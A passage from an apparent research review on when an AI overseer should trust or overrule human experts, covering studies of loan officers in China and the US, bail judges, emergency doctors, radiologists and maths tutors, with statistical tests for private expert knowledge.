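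If Khoei is right about the analysts, they did well by using public information that the models did not have. They could learn that hotels and restaurants were laying off staff without meeting a borrower. An AI overseer that read the news could know this too, but it would still have to estimate how much more often a hotel worker would default, without data from an earlier pandemic. The models recovered as lenders gathered new repayment data, and the gap narrowed over the next few years.

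Lenders that had kept human underwriters could not quickly shift much more work to them. The automated share of decisions at these lenders fell by just 2.6 percentage points, which Khoei attributes to a shortage of trained staff. Lenders that had automated everything had no underwriters to turn to. A bank that wants people to take over in a crisis therefore has to keep them in practice beforehand.

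### When a better average record justifies overruling a person

A model can have a better overall record than an officer and still be the wrong judge of some of his decisions. Suppose both assess the same 1,000 applications, and that the bank later learns the right answer in every case. They agree on 800 and are both right about 675 of these. The other 200 might look like this:

| Cases where they disagree | Number | Model right | Officer right |
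|---|---|---|---|
| The officer used only the file | 150 | 110 | 40 |
| The officer had visited the borrower | 50 | 15 | 35 |

The model is right 800 times in total and the officer 750, so a bank that had to choose one should choose the model. But if the model overruled the officer only when he had relied on the file alone, the bank would be right 820 times. The model's average record does not show how it did in the 50 cases where the officer had made a visit, because the 150 others outweigh them.

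The car-loan experiment supports overruling a person in cases like the first row. The human underwriters had little information that the machine lacked, and at the 125% threshold they had a reason to choose badly. When an officer has gathered information of his own, the bank needs evidence from cases of that kind before overruling him. Liu's officers knew borrowers only from photographs and telephone calls, yet they had some useful information that the model lacked. The hardware shop's officer probably has much more, so a model's success against underwriters who had never met their borrowers does not justify letting it overrule him.

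The model's record also has to come from conditions similar to the current ones. Even if a model had outperformed people for years before 2020, a bank would have had little reason to use it to overrule an analyst who refused a hotel worker's loan that April, early in the pandemic. An overseer could watch for such changes by checking whether the model's recent predictions were still accurate, but defaults take months or years to appear. Until then, it would be safer to refer disputed cases to a second person than to let the model decide them.

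Officers would soon learn to report a visit whenever they wanted to avoid being overruled, so a bank could not exempt every case with a visit. It would have to find out how often officers who make visits are right when the model disagrees. Ordinary records are not enough, because they do not show whether refused borrowers would have repaid. The car lender solved a similar problem by choosing at random between human and machine underwriting. A bank could do the same on a smaller scale by letting the officer decide a random half of the disputed cases and the model the other half, with a limit on loan size.

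## A Chinese lender that added loan officers to its AI

Loan officers made the decisions at a small-business lender in Zhejiang province, in eastern China, from 2016 to 2020, and an AI system made them from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, officers have decided with advice from the AI. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used the lender's records to find out when officers improved on that advice.

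The lender brought people back for two reasons. Chinese regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, so it could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover the risk. Stronger competition also pushed it to look for a wider range of customers, and soft information probably matters more for them. It hired experienced officers from other financial institutions.

### From application to decision

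A customer officer first helps the applicant complete the application. The AI combines the application with more than 20,000 variables from the central bank's credit registry, data vendors and records of personal spending. It then produces a report that recommends approval or denial. The report also suggests an amount, an interest rate and a term, even when it recommends denial.

The lender then assigns the case at random to a loan officer, who meets the applicant and the customer officer online for about 30 minutes. The loan officer can change the terms or reverse the recommendation, but has to write down the reasons and anything new from the meeting. This tests what people can learn in half an hour, whereas the hardware shop's officer had eight years to get to know the owner.

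The study covers 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The AI would have denied 61% of them. The officers also offered more generous terms than the AI. Their average credit limit was 161,846 yuan (about $22,000), compared with the AI's 126,947 yuan. They charged 14.5% interest instead of 18.2% and gave borrowers 25 months to repay instead of 17.

### Estimating profits the AI never made

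Chen and colleagues measure what an officer added to each loan as

contribution = 100 × (actual profit − estimated profit on the AI's terms) / amount borrowed.

In Chen and colleagues' worked example, the AI recommended a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8% interest, and the officer approved 200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000, on which the lender made 5,933 yuan. Chen and colleagues assume that he would have drawn half as much, 50,000 yuan, with half the limit. At the AI's rate, the lender would have made 3,491 yuan on that, so the officer contributed 2,442 yuan, or 2.44% of the amount borrowed.

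By this measure, officers added 0.21% on average. Chen and colleagues report a median of 0.18%, with gains on 57% of loans. But in their December 2025 draft, the average was about −0.5%, the median was 0.02% and only 52% of loans showed a gain. The results probably changed because the two versions treat loans that the AI would have denied differently. The draft appears to have credited the AI with the interest rate it suggested for those loans. The newer version assumes that the lender would have lent the money to somebody else at the previous month's average rate, which was lower. So whether officers helped on average depends on the return assumed for the AI when it would have denied a loan.

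The worked example is just as sensitive to this assumption. The AI's limit would have covered everything the borrower drew. If he had drawn the full 100,000 yuan at the AI's rate, the lender would have made about 6,982 yuan, and the officer's changes would have cost it 1.05% of the loan. Chen and colleagues defend their assumption by showing that borrowing rose almost in proportion to the limit, but officers may have given higher limits to people who wanted to borrow more. When Chen and colleagues instead assumed that borrowers would have drawn the same amount, capped at the AI's limit, most of their results weakened.

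The measure also favours large loans. Officers raised the average profit per loan by 9%, but they approved 27% more credit. The calculation discounts repayments at the rate banks charge each other, which is far below what these borrowers pay, so a bigger loan nearly always looks more profitable if the borrower repays. A lender that was short of money might have preferred the AI's smaller loans.

In a discussion of *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Liu objects most strongly to the assumption that a borrower would have been just as likely to default under the AI's loan terms. If an officer doubles a loan, the borrower may fall behind on payments that he could have managed on the smaller one. The calculation counts the AI's smaller loan as bad too, which hides part of the officer's mistake. Chen and colleagues got similar results after dropping all loans in default, but that removes the cases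 Liu is worried about.

The study also cannot show whether officers prevented defaults, because the lender almost always recovered its money eventually. China has no personal bankruptcy, and the lender's collectors may contact a borrower's relatives and business associates before going to court.

The data also leave out rejected applications, because the law does not allow the lender to keep them. Chen and colleagues argue that this matters little because officers rarely rejected anyone the AI had approved. Liu wants to see how many they rejected. Officers will tend to approve a loan if they hear something encouraging in the meeting and may reject it if they hear something worrying, so the sample probably makes soft information look more useful than it was. For agency problems, Liu thinks the bias may instead make the harm look too small.

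### Which comments went with better results

Chen and colleagues used the officers' written comments as a proxy for soft information. They had research assistants sort 2,000 comments by topic, then trained a language model on these to sort the rest. They also looked for signs of agency problems and of cognitive limits, such as fatigue. The table compares loans with and without each feature.

| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | Difference in the officer's contribution (percentage points) |
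|---|---|---|
| **Soft information** | | |
| Comment among the longest quarter | 25% | +0.37 |
| Comment on business prospects | 14% | +0.22 |
| Comment on family support | 13% | +0.46 |
| Comment explaining a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | 15% | +0.44 |
| Referral by a client or acquaintance | 34% | +0.22 |
| **Agency problems** | | |
| Officer and borrower from the same province | 5% | −1.00 |
| Customer officer in a remote area | 13% | −0.60 |
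| Officer behind the usual pace of approvals | 41% | −0.70 |
| **Cognitive limits** | | |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | 38% | −1.47 |
| Officer requested documents the AI had processed | 18% | −0.48 |
| Decision at a peak hour | 26% | −0.23 |
| Decision just before or after a holiday | 5% | −0.39 |

These effects are small next to the variation between loans, which had a standard deviation of 6.2 points. The effects of soft information were 3.5% to 7.5% of that standard deviation, those of agency problems 10% to 16%, and those of cognitive limits 4% to 24%. If contributions followed a bell curve, a loan with a comment on family support would have a higher contribution than one without about 52 times in 100.

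Some comments supplied facts that the AI's data probably lacked. One officer wrote that a client's two daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business. Others explained a worrying fact already in the data, such as a rise in debt that had paid for work on the family home, now finished. In the December 2025 draft, explaining a lawsuit was associated with a gain of 1.07 points on loans that the AI would have denied, and 0.16 points, too small to distinguish from zero, on loans that it would have approved. This makes sense if the AI detected the warning sign but had no way to get the borrower's explanation. But officers presumably approved such loans only when they believed the explanation, so the 1.07 points may partly reflect which loans reached the sample.

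A shared home province between officer and borrower was associated with worse results, so favouritism seems to have outweighed any extra knowledge the officer had. Yanting Chen and co-authors studied a lender that first gave its officers credit scores as advice, then let an algorithm decide unless an officer overrode it. The scores alone did not reduce bias. Once the algorithm's decision became the default, officers made only modest changes to it, and the gap between how much local and nonlocal borrowers could borrow against their collateral shrank substantially.

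The evidence on cognitive limits is harder to interpret. One Zhejiang officer said that, after more than ten years in the job, "we have better judgement than the model." Chen and colleagues think such distrust explains the poor results for borrowers with several loans, because the AI should have an advantage in such complicated cases. The officers may also simply have found these cases difficult. An officer who asks to see bank statements the AI has already processed may distrust it or just be careful.

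### Making officers answer for loan quality

Until July 2024, the lender had no formal policy for evaluating its officers, who had good reason to focus on the number of loans they approved. A large screen in the meeting room showed everyone's progress in real time. From 1 July, the lender gave equal weight to the number of loans and to the default rate on loans approved in the previous 12 months, after which several of the effects changed.

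| Feature of the loan | Effect in January–June (points) | Effect in July–December (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Comment on business prospects | +0.02 | +0.47 |
| Comment on family support | +0.20 | +0.79 |
| Officer and borrower from the same province | −1.57 | −0.31 |
| Customer officer in a remote area | −0.88 | −0.20 |
| Officer behind the usual pace of approvals | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | −1.32 | −1.72 |
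| Decision at a peak hour | 0.00 | −0.60 |

Comments about prospects and family became better signs of a profitable decision, and favouritism seems to have done less damage. But officers did worse when they were behind on approvals or working at busy times. Chen and colleagues suggest that the policy made officers trust the AI less and tired them more, because each decision now mattered more to them.

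The policy may not have caused all of this. At about the same time, the lender separated the loan department from the department that brought in applications. The officers also had six more months of experience with the AI, and no comparison group kept the old rules.

Whatever the cause, a comment about a borrower's family meant more in the autumn than in the spring. An AI overseer trained on the spring comments would have given the autumn ones too little weight.

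### A slider for half of the lenders

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, had a control group, so they didn't have to guess what would have happened without human judgment. They worked with Credit2B, an American company that scores business customers for suppliers. A supplier that delivers goods before the customer pays is in effect making a short loan, called trade credit. Credit2B used a neural network to predict whether each customer would pay on time, and recommended how much credit to allow.

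The experiment covered 428 suppliers and close to 500,000 of their customers. At the end of November 2018, Credit2B gave a random half of the suppliers a slider to raise or lower the recommended credit limit. The instructions were to use it if they had private information about a customer. The other half still saw a fixed recommendation, and internal controls limited how far their employees could depart from it. Neither group knew about the experiment.

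Over the next three months, departures from the recommendation grew 18% more in the slider group than in the control group. Suppliers with the slider moved credit from some customers to others without lending more in total. Payment behaviour and credit scores then improved more among their customers than among the control group's.

The improvement in credit risk came entirely from private firms that had neither public accounts nor a social media presence. The slider made no difference among public companies or private firms that used social media. Costello and colleagues conclude that the model could already use unconventional data about firms that economists had regarded as opaque. Models have improved a great deal since 2018, so there may now be fewer customers about whom a supplier has information that the model lacks.

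When suppliers competed for the same customers, those with the slider took on worse credit risks than the control group, but their future orders grew more. An overseer that looked only at late payments would have considered these decisions poor, but a supplier may sensibly accept some late payments in return for sales. An overseer therefore has to know what the decision-maker is trying to achieve.

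The experiment was short, and Costello sat on the company's advisory board. The average supplier had more than 7,000 customers, so its staff could have known only a few of them well. The slider recorded how far a supplier disagreed with the model but not why. An overseer could check over time whether those adjustments improved results, but it could not examine the reasons for them.

### Deciding before and after seeing the advice

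In Zhejiang, officers read the AI's report before they meet the applicant, so nobody knows what they would have decided without it. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which loan evaluators first decided alone, then saw an algorithm's recommendation and made a final decision. The experiment's four versions varied whether evaluators saw limited or rich information about the applicant and whether the algorithm disclosed its rationale.

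The final decisions were better than those of either the evaluators or the algorithm alone. According to Lu's research summary, *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, this was true of both approvals and denials. Disclosing the rationale helped when evaluators had rich information but made collaboration less valuable when they had little. Perhaps people with few facts of their own cannot tell a good explanation from a bad one.

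In an interview for ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu explained that the algorithm was already very accurate and that the gains came from correcting a fairly small number of mistakes. Too much disagreement with the algorithm made decisions worse. Evaluators were best at choosing when to disagree if the algorithm's output seemed contradictory, such as if it recommended approval but highlighted mostly warning signs. The main benefit was that they rejected fewer qualified borrowers.

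According to the article, loan officers did better when they "were encouraged to critically evaluate" the recommendations. But the experiment varied the information and the explanations, so it does not show that telling people to be sceptical would help. Wang and colleagues also found that differences in how people and the algorithm reached decisions led to more disagreement but did not make it more useful.

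These evaluators could improve on the algorithm without meeting the borrower, by noticing that its reasons did not fit together. An AI overseer could do much of that, but it would be harder for it to replace an officer who disagreed with the algorithm because of something the borrower said. A bank could distinguish these two reasons for disagreeing by recording officers' decisions before and after the meeting, as with the telephone calls in Liu's study.

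### What an AI overseer could learn from short comments

A written comment partly hardens soft information, much as the attorneys' reports to the early credit bureaus did. It records the officer's main reason for the decision but leaves out the borrower's tone, any hesitation and the questions the officer did not ask.

Some comments contain claims that an AI overseer could check. One officer wrote that a borrower expected a legal dispute to end within one or two months, after which the business would start to bring in cash. The overseer could look up the case two months later. If disputes that this officer reports will end soon usually last longer, the overseer could trust the next such comment less, without waiting for a loan to go bad.

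Another officer consulted a Ms. Pan, who had handled an earlier application from the borrower's spouse and thought the couple generally credible. The overseer cannot verify their credibility, but it could ask Ms. Pan whether she said so and check whether borrowers she vouched for in the past repaid their loans.

A comment that the borrower "demonstrates strong operational capability" gives the overseer much less usable information. At most, the overseer could learn whether this officer's praise tends to go with good results. The Zhejiang data are not ideal even for that, because every comment in them accompanies an approval. An AI trained on them would learn how officers justify lending but not what they write when they have concerns about a borrower.

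Officers would also write differently if they knew an AI was scoring their comments. Long comments and mentions of family were associated with better results in 2024, when officers had no reason to think either would earn them credit. If a bank began to reward them, officers could easily pad their comments and invent supportive relatives.

Language models make this even easier. *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process* summarises another experiment, in which 59 professional evaluators judged 1,000 microloan applications and the researchers varied the share written with a language model. When the share was 15% to 30%, evaluators approved more qualified borrowers and defaults did not rise. At 60% to 75%, the applications became too similar to be informative. The evaluators put in less effort and became more reluctant to approve loans, and the loans they did approve performed worse. Loan officers'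 comments could lose their value in the same way if most officers let a model write them.

A bank could reduce the temptation by scoring only whether an officer's short-term predictions came true, rather than how the comments read. Officers might then make only safe predictions, such as that an established shop will still be open in March, so the overseer should give credit only for predictions that the record did not already make likely. The Zhejiang lender could also record its online meetings, and the overseer could compare a random sample of recordings with the officers' comments. This would reveal whether an officer had made up a detail such as a son, but not whether the officer had judged a real son correctly.

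Being checked by an AI can make people work harder. *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process* also describes a field experiment on purchasing at a Chinese environmental technology firm. Buyers put in more effort when only their managers saw an AI's recommendations. When the buyers saw the recommendations, they relied on them too much, and costs rose. The extra effort fits Stein's model if the buyers could prove what they had found, for instance by showing a manager a lower quotation.

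## Testing whether an expert knows something the record does not

A loan officer who learns something about a borrower often cannot prove it. But if he knows more than the file shows, his predictions should be right more often than the best predictions made from the file alone. An overseer can test for this without finding out what he knows.

### Swapping predictions between matching borrowers

Suppose two borrowers have identical files and the officer rates one of them higher. Two years later, one has repaid and the other has defaulted. A model that used only the file would have given both the same score. If the officer also relied only on the file, he would have had an even chance of giving the higher rating to the borrower who repaid.

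A bank could collect 100 such pairs by matching each borrower who defaulted with one who repaid and had the same file. Suppose the officer had rated the repayer higher in 60 of the pairs. A guesser would do at least that well about 3% of the time, so this is fairly good evidence that the officer knew something extra. It would be weaker evidence if the bank had chosen this officer because of the high score, since among 50 officers who were all guessing, one or two would probably reach 60. The same success rate would also be weaker evidence with only 20 pairs, because a guesser would get at least 12 right about a quarter of the time.

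*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) develops a general version of this test. The overseer pairs cases that are as alike as possible on the record and measures the accuracy of the expert's predictions. It then tosses a coin for each pair, swaps the two predictions on heads, and measures the accuracy again. It repeats this shuffling and measuring, say, 1,000 times. If the expert used only the record, his real predictions should be about as accurate as the shuffled ones. If almost none of the shuffled sets are as accurate as his real predictions, he was probably using information outside the record.

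In symbols, the test looks for evidence against

Y ⊥ Ŷ | X,

where X is the record, Ŷ is the expert's prediction and Y is what happened. The formula means that for anyone who already has X, Ŷ is no further help in predicting Y.

An expert can pass this test and still be less accurate than a model. In Alur and colleagues' example, the outcome depends equally on X, which is on the record, and on U, which only the expert can see. The model uses X precisely, while the expert notices only whether X and U are high or low, and his judgment varies from day to day. He loses so much of the information in X that he may do worse than the model overall, but his predictions still contain information about U that the model can't get. So comparing average accuracy, as the car-loan experiment did, cannot show whether the people knew anything that wasn't on the record.

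### Emergency doctors and a bleeding score

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three American hospitals with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. Emergency doctors decided whether to admit each patient. Hospitals can also use the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which estimates the risk from nine facts such as pulse and blood pressure. They counted an admission as correct if the patient then needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. They counted sending a patient home as correct if the patient neither died nor had to come back within 30 days.

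The doctors admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% of all patients had one of these bad outcomes. Their decisions were right 55% of the time, and they admitted 99% of the patients who needed it. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and would have caught 98% of the patients who needed admission. A cutoff of 7 would have been right 79% of the time but would have sent home more than a quarter of the patients who needed admission.

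When two patients had the same nine facts and the doctors admitted only one, they usually chose the right patient, even though the score looks at least as good as the doctors.

| Pairs of patients | Pairs where swapping makes the decisions worse | Pairs where swapping makes them better | Chance of doing this well without extra information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 6% |
| 250 | 12 | 1 | 0.3% |
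| 1,000 | 42 | 2 | Under 0.1% |
| 1,808 | 66 | 4 | Under 0.1% |

In most pairs, swapping changed nothing because the doctors had made the same decision for both patients or the patients had the same outcome, so the test needs many pairs. With only 100 pairs, these doctors would have narrowly failed the usual 5% standard, so a failed test may just mean there were too few cases. In the largest sample, 265 pairs were not exact matches, so recorded differences might explain part of that result, but the smaller samples contained only exact matches.

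The doctors may have asked patients whether they took blood thinners, which make bleeding worse. The score ignores these drugs, but a patient's medical record may list them, in which case an AI overseer that reads the whole record would know about them too. The study therefore shows that doctors knew something beyond the nine facts, but that information could have been in the full record. To test for private information, an overseer has to match cases on everything it can read.

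### When no two records match

Matching on everything in the record soon becomes impossible. Even with only nine facts, matching split 2,893 of these patients into 669 groups, most containing just a handful of people. If an overseer also reads pages of notes about each borrower, no two files will match.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, group patients whom a chosen family of models cannot tell apart. Within each group, no model in the family can predict outcomes much better than by giving every patient the same risk. If an expert's decisions still predict outcomes within a group, they add something those models lack. The researchers used small decision trees, with at most three questions about each patient, to divide the patients into seven groups, and found that the doctors' decisions still added information.

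This information was hard to turn into better predictions. Adding the doctors' decisions to the model reduced its average squared error from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The doctors' judgment was more useful in some groups than in others. Consulting the doctors in only one of the seven groups would have automated 86% of decisions and cut needless admissions from 77% to 54% of the patients who could safely go home. But it would have caught only 97.4% of the patients who needed admission, and medical guidelines call for at least 99%.

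An expert can also beat a family of models by reading the same record better. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, compared three radiologists with eight AI models that looked for collapsed lungs in 500 chest X-rays. The radiologists did no better overall, but they correctly cleared some of the patients in the 148 X-rays where all eight models reported a collapse. They had seen only the X-rays, so their advantage came from skill, not private information. A better model might learn that skill from X-rays alone, whereas no model could learn from the hardware shop's accounts that the owner had paid a wholesaler out of her savings.

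The radiologists' advantage was also modest. One of them correctly ruled out a collapse in 43% of the patients without one but missed it in 16% of those who had one. This implies that he was right about 107 of the 148 patients, while the models, which answered yes for every patient, were right about 106. The correct answers were set by a majority vote of five other radiologists, who may have shared some of his habits.

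### Bail judges who override an algorithm

A bank can compare two applicants only if it knows what happened to both, but it never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions determine which cases have known outcomes. In the invented town of Northton, most of what loan officers learned in interviews led to refusals, so a test that used only approved loans would miss it and could make knowledgeable officers look ignorant. The hospital study largely avoided this problem because the researchers could see whether patients came back after doctors sent them home.

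Nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a way to estimate these missing outcomes. They studied 62 judges and 37,855 bail cases in a large American city. The law there directs judges to release most defendants before trial while limiting misconduct, defined as missed court dates or new arrests. An algorithm recommends release or detention, and the judges overrode it in 18% of cases.

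If we assume first that none of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct, and then that all of them would have, we learn only that between 0% and 98% of judges do worse than the algorithm, a range too wide to be useful. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. The behavior of defendants whose judges released nearly everyone is therefore a rough guide to how the defendants detained by stricter judges would have behaved. Angelova and colleagues plotted the misconduct rate among each judge's released defendants against the share of defendants the judge released, drew a line through the points and extended it to 100%. They estimated that 14.7% of defendants would have committed misconduct if all had been released.

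Angelova and colleagues repeated this for defendants below each risk score to get the misconduct rate that the algorithm would have produced at any release rate. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Otherwise, a judge might look bad at predicting misconduct just because they preferred to release more people.

An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they used their discretion, and 10% did better. About 69% did worse than if they had chosen the same number of defendants at random, with a standard error of 14 points. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. The actual rate among released defendants was 15.9%, higher than the estimate for releasing everybody.

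Judges' earlier results partly predicted their later ones, so the differences between judges were not just luck. If a judge's earlier cases suggested a misconduct rate one point worse than the algorithm's, the judge's later cases were on average 0.69 points worse. But even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, the estimates were too imprecise to reliably identify the best 10% of judges.

The better judges did seem to know something beyond the facts available to the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues built a model that imitated judges' decisions using only those facts, much as Liu did with loan officers. The better judges outperformed this model, while the others did worse than the model. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

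However, much of this information was private only in that the algorithm did not use it. The judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, without speaking to the defendant. The report could mention that someone was homeless or showed signs of mental illness, and an AI overseer could read that too. The study is therefore good evidence against letting every judge override an algorithm freely, but we can learn little from it about an officer who has known a borrower for eight years.

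A bank that assigned applications to officers at random could use the same method, but it would work less well if the bank refused many applicants. The court released 83% of defendants, and some judges released nearly all of theirs, so the method required little extrapolation beyond the data. The Chinese lender that Liu studied approved fewer than half of its applicants.

### Whether bankers' discretion predicts default

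Liberti and Petersen's doubts about loan officers' discretion rest partly on two studies. Degryse and co-authors (2013) found that soft information added to what public information, such as accounts, could predict about default, but that officers' discretionary actions did not. Brown and co-authors (2012) found that officers used discretion to keep a borrower's credit steady, and that their discretionary changes contained little information.

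A loan officer can evidently have useful information without making decisions that reflect it. He may be using his discretion for something else, such as keeping a customer happy. His decision may also change the outcome. If he gives larger loans to the borrowers he trusts, those borrowers might default as often as everyone else, even though he was right about them, because larger debts are harder to repay.

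The same difficulty arises with college advisers, whose help is meant to affect students' results. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the pairing test to check whether advisers' actions predict students' later results beyond what administrative data can explain. It treats such a link as necessary but not sufficient for showing that advisers target their help expertly. A bank could more simply have the officer record how likely he thinks repayment is before he sets the size of the loan. It could then test his judgment separately from his decision by comparing borrowers with similar loans.

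In *Does Discretion in Lending Increase Bank Risk?*, Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2012) studied more than 60,000 business borrowers at German savings banks. The banks calculated a rating from each firm's accounts, then used other information to raise it for 25% of firms and lower it for 60%. Smaller banks used more discretion and lent to firms with weaker accounts, but these firms defaulted no more often.

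Liberti and Petersen cite this study as showing that discretion did not affect how a bank's loans performed. But loans with weaker files performed equally well, which suggests that officers chose well, as at the single German savings bank they also cite. Gropp and colleagues also found that firms with raised ratings defaulted less than the baseline and firms with lowered ratings defaulted more. They conclude that officers, if anything, used soft information too cautiously. Some adjustments were based on hard information, such as account activity and credit registries, so it is unclear how much the officers' own judgment contributed.

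### How many loans a test needs

Suppose a bank wants to know whether letting officers override its model reduces defaults from 10% to 8%. It randomly divides its loans into two groups and allows overrides in only one. It accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The number of loans it needs in each group is approximately

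n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two default rates. With 0.10 and 0.08, the answer is about 3,200. Smaller improvements are much harder to detect.

| Default rate without overrides | Default rate with overrides | Loans needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 430 |
| 10% | 8% | 3,200 |
| 10% | 9% | 13,500 |

At the Zhejiang lender, the average officer approved about 770 loans in a year, so one officer would need more than four years to approve 3,200. The pairing test can work with fewer loans because it compares similar ones, but each pair must include a loan that defaulted. At a default rate of 10%, 100 pairs would require at least 1,000 loans. An officer with 25 corporate borrowers, one of whom defaults each year, would need 100 years to produce 100 pairs.

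Combining the results of many officers gives an answer sooner, but that answer describes the average officer, and the bail study suggests that individuals can differ widely.

The bank also has to wait to see which loans default, and an officer's behaviour may change in the meantime, as it did in the experiment with volume-based pay that Agarwal and Ben-David studied. *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* reports that after the pay change, the approved loans looked no different on the record, but the bank's default model lost its predictive power.

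### Trusting an officer and judging one decision

Suppose the tests show that 70 of 100 applicants with files like the hardware shop owner's would repay. The officer recommends 40 of them, and 34 of those, or 85%, would repay. If he now recommends the shop owner, the overseer can reasonably raise its estimate of her chance of repaying from 70% to 85%.

But it cannot tell whether she is one of the 34 or one of the 6, because all 40 look the same. Seeing whether she repays would not settle whether the officer judged her correctly, since most borrowers with files like hers repay anyway. A test of this kind can justify trusting a decision-maker over many cases without showing that any one decision was right.

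A bank can often accept six bad loans out of 40 if the other 34 earn enough to cover the losses. Mistakes are harder to accept for a sound borrower whom the loan officer misjudges, or for a defendant whom one of the better bail judges wrongly detains, because neither benefits from the decision-maker's good average.

A good record also does not rule out a dishonest decision. If one of the 40 loans the officer recommends is to his cousin, his results will barely change, so the overseer still has to check each case for conflicts of interest. His success with small shops does not show that he can judge a restaurant chain, so the overseer should rely on his record only for cases similar to those in it.

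### Decisions too rare for a track record

Some decisions are so rare that nobody builds a record. A bank's directors may decide only once whether to buy a large rival. They have no matching case to compare it with, and if they buy the rival, they will never see what would have happened otherwise. Even if a director made one such decision a year and got eight out of ten right, a guesser would do at least that well about 5% of the time, and the earliest decisions would be ten years old by then.

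An overseer might instead test the director on smaller predictions, such as how many of the rival's customers will leave in the next three months. Accurate predictions would suggest that she understands the rival's business, but not that she is right about the purchase. The bail judges' skill persisted from one set of cases to the next, but both sets involved the same kind of decision.

Evidence about an expert's peers can help when the expert has no track record. If an overseer knows nothing about a new bail judge except that 90% of the judge's colleagues do worse than an algorithm, it has good reason to prefer the algorithm. But for a purchase with few precedents, there may be no comparable group of experts and no proven algorithm.

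High stakes also make a good success rate less reassuring. An officer who earns the bank $1,000 on each of 99 loans and loses $1 million on the hundredth has been right 99% of the time but has cost the bank about $900,000. An overseer can sometimes limit such a loss by splitting a decision into stages. It could approve a quarter of a large loan now, ask the officer to predict what the borrower will achieve in six months, and release the rest only if the prediction comes true. This would give some evidence about this particular borrower, but the bank can't run such a trial with a purchase it cannot undo.

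## Maths tutors and research judgment: can a model learn what experts cannot explain?

A track record can show an overseer that an expert knows something without revealing what it is. If the overseer could learn the expert's skill from his past work, it could judge the substance of a single decision. Two studies from 2026 tested whether language models can learn this way, with conflicting results. In one, a model wrote down how good maths teachers respond to mistakes, and its account was more useful than the teachers' own. In the other, models tried to predict which research proposals experienced researchers would prefer, and most did no better than chance.

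### Writing down what good tutors do

*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) starts from Polanyi's idea that people know more than they can tell. It uses 700 excerpts from online maths lessons with American primary school pupils, each ending with a pupil's mistake and a novice tutor's reply. For an earlier project, *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap* (2024), experienced teachers wrote what they would have said instead. In one excerpt, the problem is that Mike has 4 cookies and eats 3, and the pupil answers that he has 10 left. The novice praises the attempt and awards a point. The teacher also praises it, but then suggests drawing four cookies and erasing the three that Mike eats.

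The earlier project's researchers had also interviewed four expert tutors about how they decide what to say. They condensed the answers into three steps: work out the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the purpose of that strategy. Each step had a list of options, such as asking a question or giving a hint.

Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, 320 excerpts with both replies and asked it to write down the steps that experts go through. It wrote one version that could have any number of steps, one that had to have exactly three, and one without seeing any excerpts.

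They tested each set of steps first with GPT-4o, which used it to reply to 122 new mistakes, and then with people who had never tutored maths. Each person studied one set of steps, with three worked examples, and replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored every reply from 0 to 10 for caring and for usefulness, which meant helping the pupil find the error instead of giving away the answer. It also scored its own replies for how human they sounded.

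| Guidance | Model's replies: gain over no guidance | Novices in group | Novices' replies: points behind the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99 | 0.84 |
| Three steps from interviews with experts | 0.47 | 87 | 0.43 |
| Model's steps, no excerpts | 0.43 | 85 | 0.48 |
| Model's steps from excerpts, limited to three | 0.62 | 94 | 0.46 |
| Model's steps from excerpts, any number | 0.72 | 91 | −0.09 |

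The unrestricted steps from the excerpts did best in both tests. Novices who used them scored slightly above the experts, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.61 points below to 0.78 above, so the study does not show that they matched the experts.

Limiting the model to three steps removed its advantage among novices. The format of the guidance may therefore have mattered as much as whether it came from the model or the experts. Beginners using the experts' framework have to choose from long lists of options, while the model's eight steps are instructions that anyone can follow in order.

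### The habit that the interviews played down

The model's steps improved the novices' replies more than the experts' stated steps did, mostly in tone. They raised the novices' caring score by 0.82 points more, but the difference in usefulness was small enough to be due to chance. The second of the model's eight steps is to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and the last is to end with encouragement. About 60% of the replies from the group given these steps opened with a phrase such as "Good try", compared with about 40% from the group whose steps came from the model's general knowledge.

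In their interviews, the experts listed encouragement as one option among many, but they gave it so regularly that the model learned it as a rule. Their behaviour revealed something they had understated in the interviews. The finding is modest, because any of the teachers could probably have confirmed the rule if asked.

Cho and colleagues checked whether the model had merely copied the experts' style. When it saw only one to three excerpts, replies based on its steps scored near or below the experts' own. With many more excerpts, the scores rose above the experts' and levelled off. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that the model learned how experts decide. But a habit of style, such as opening with praise, would also become clearer with more examples.

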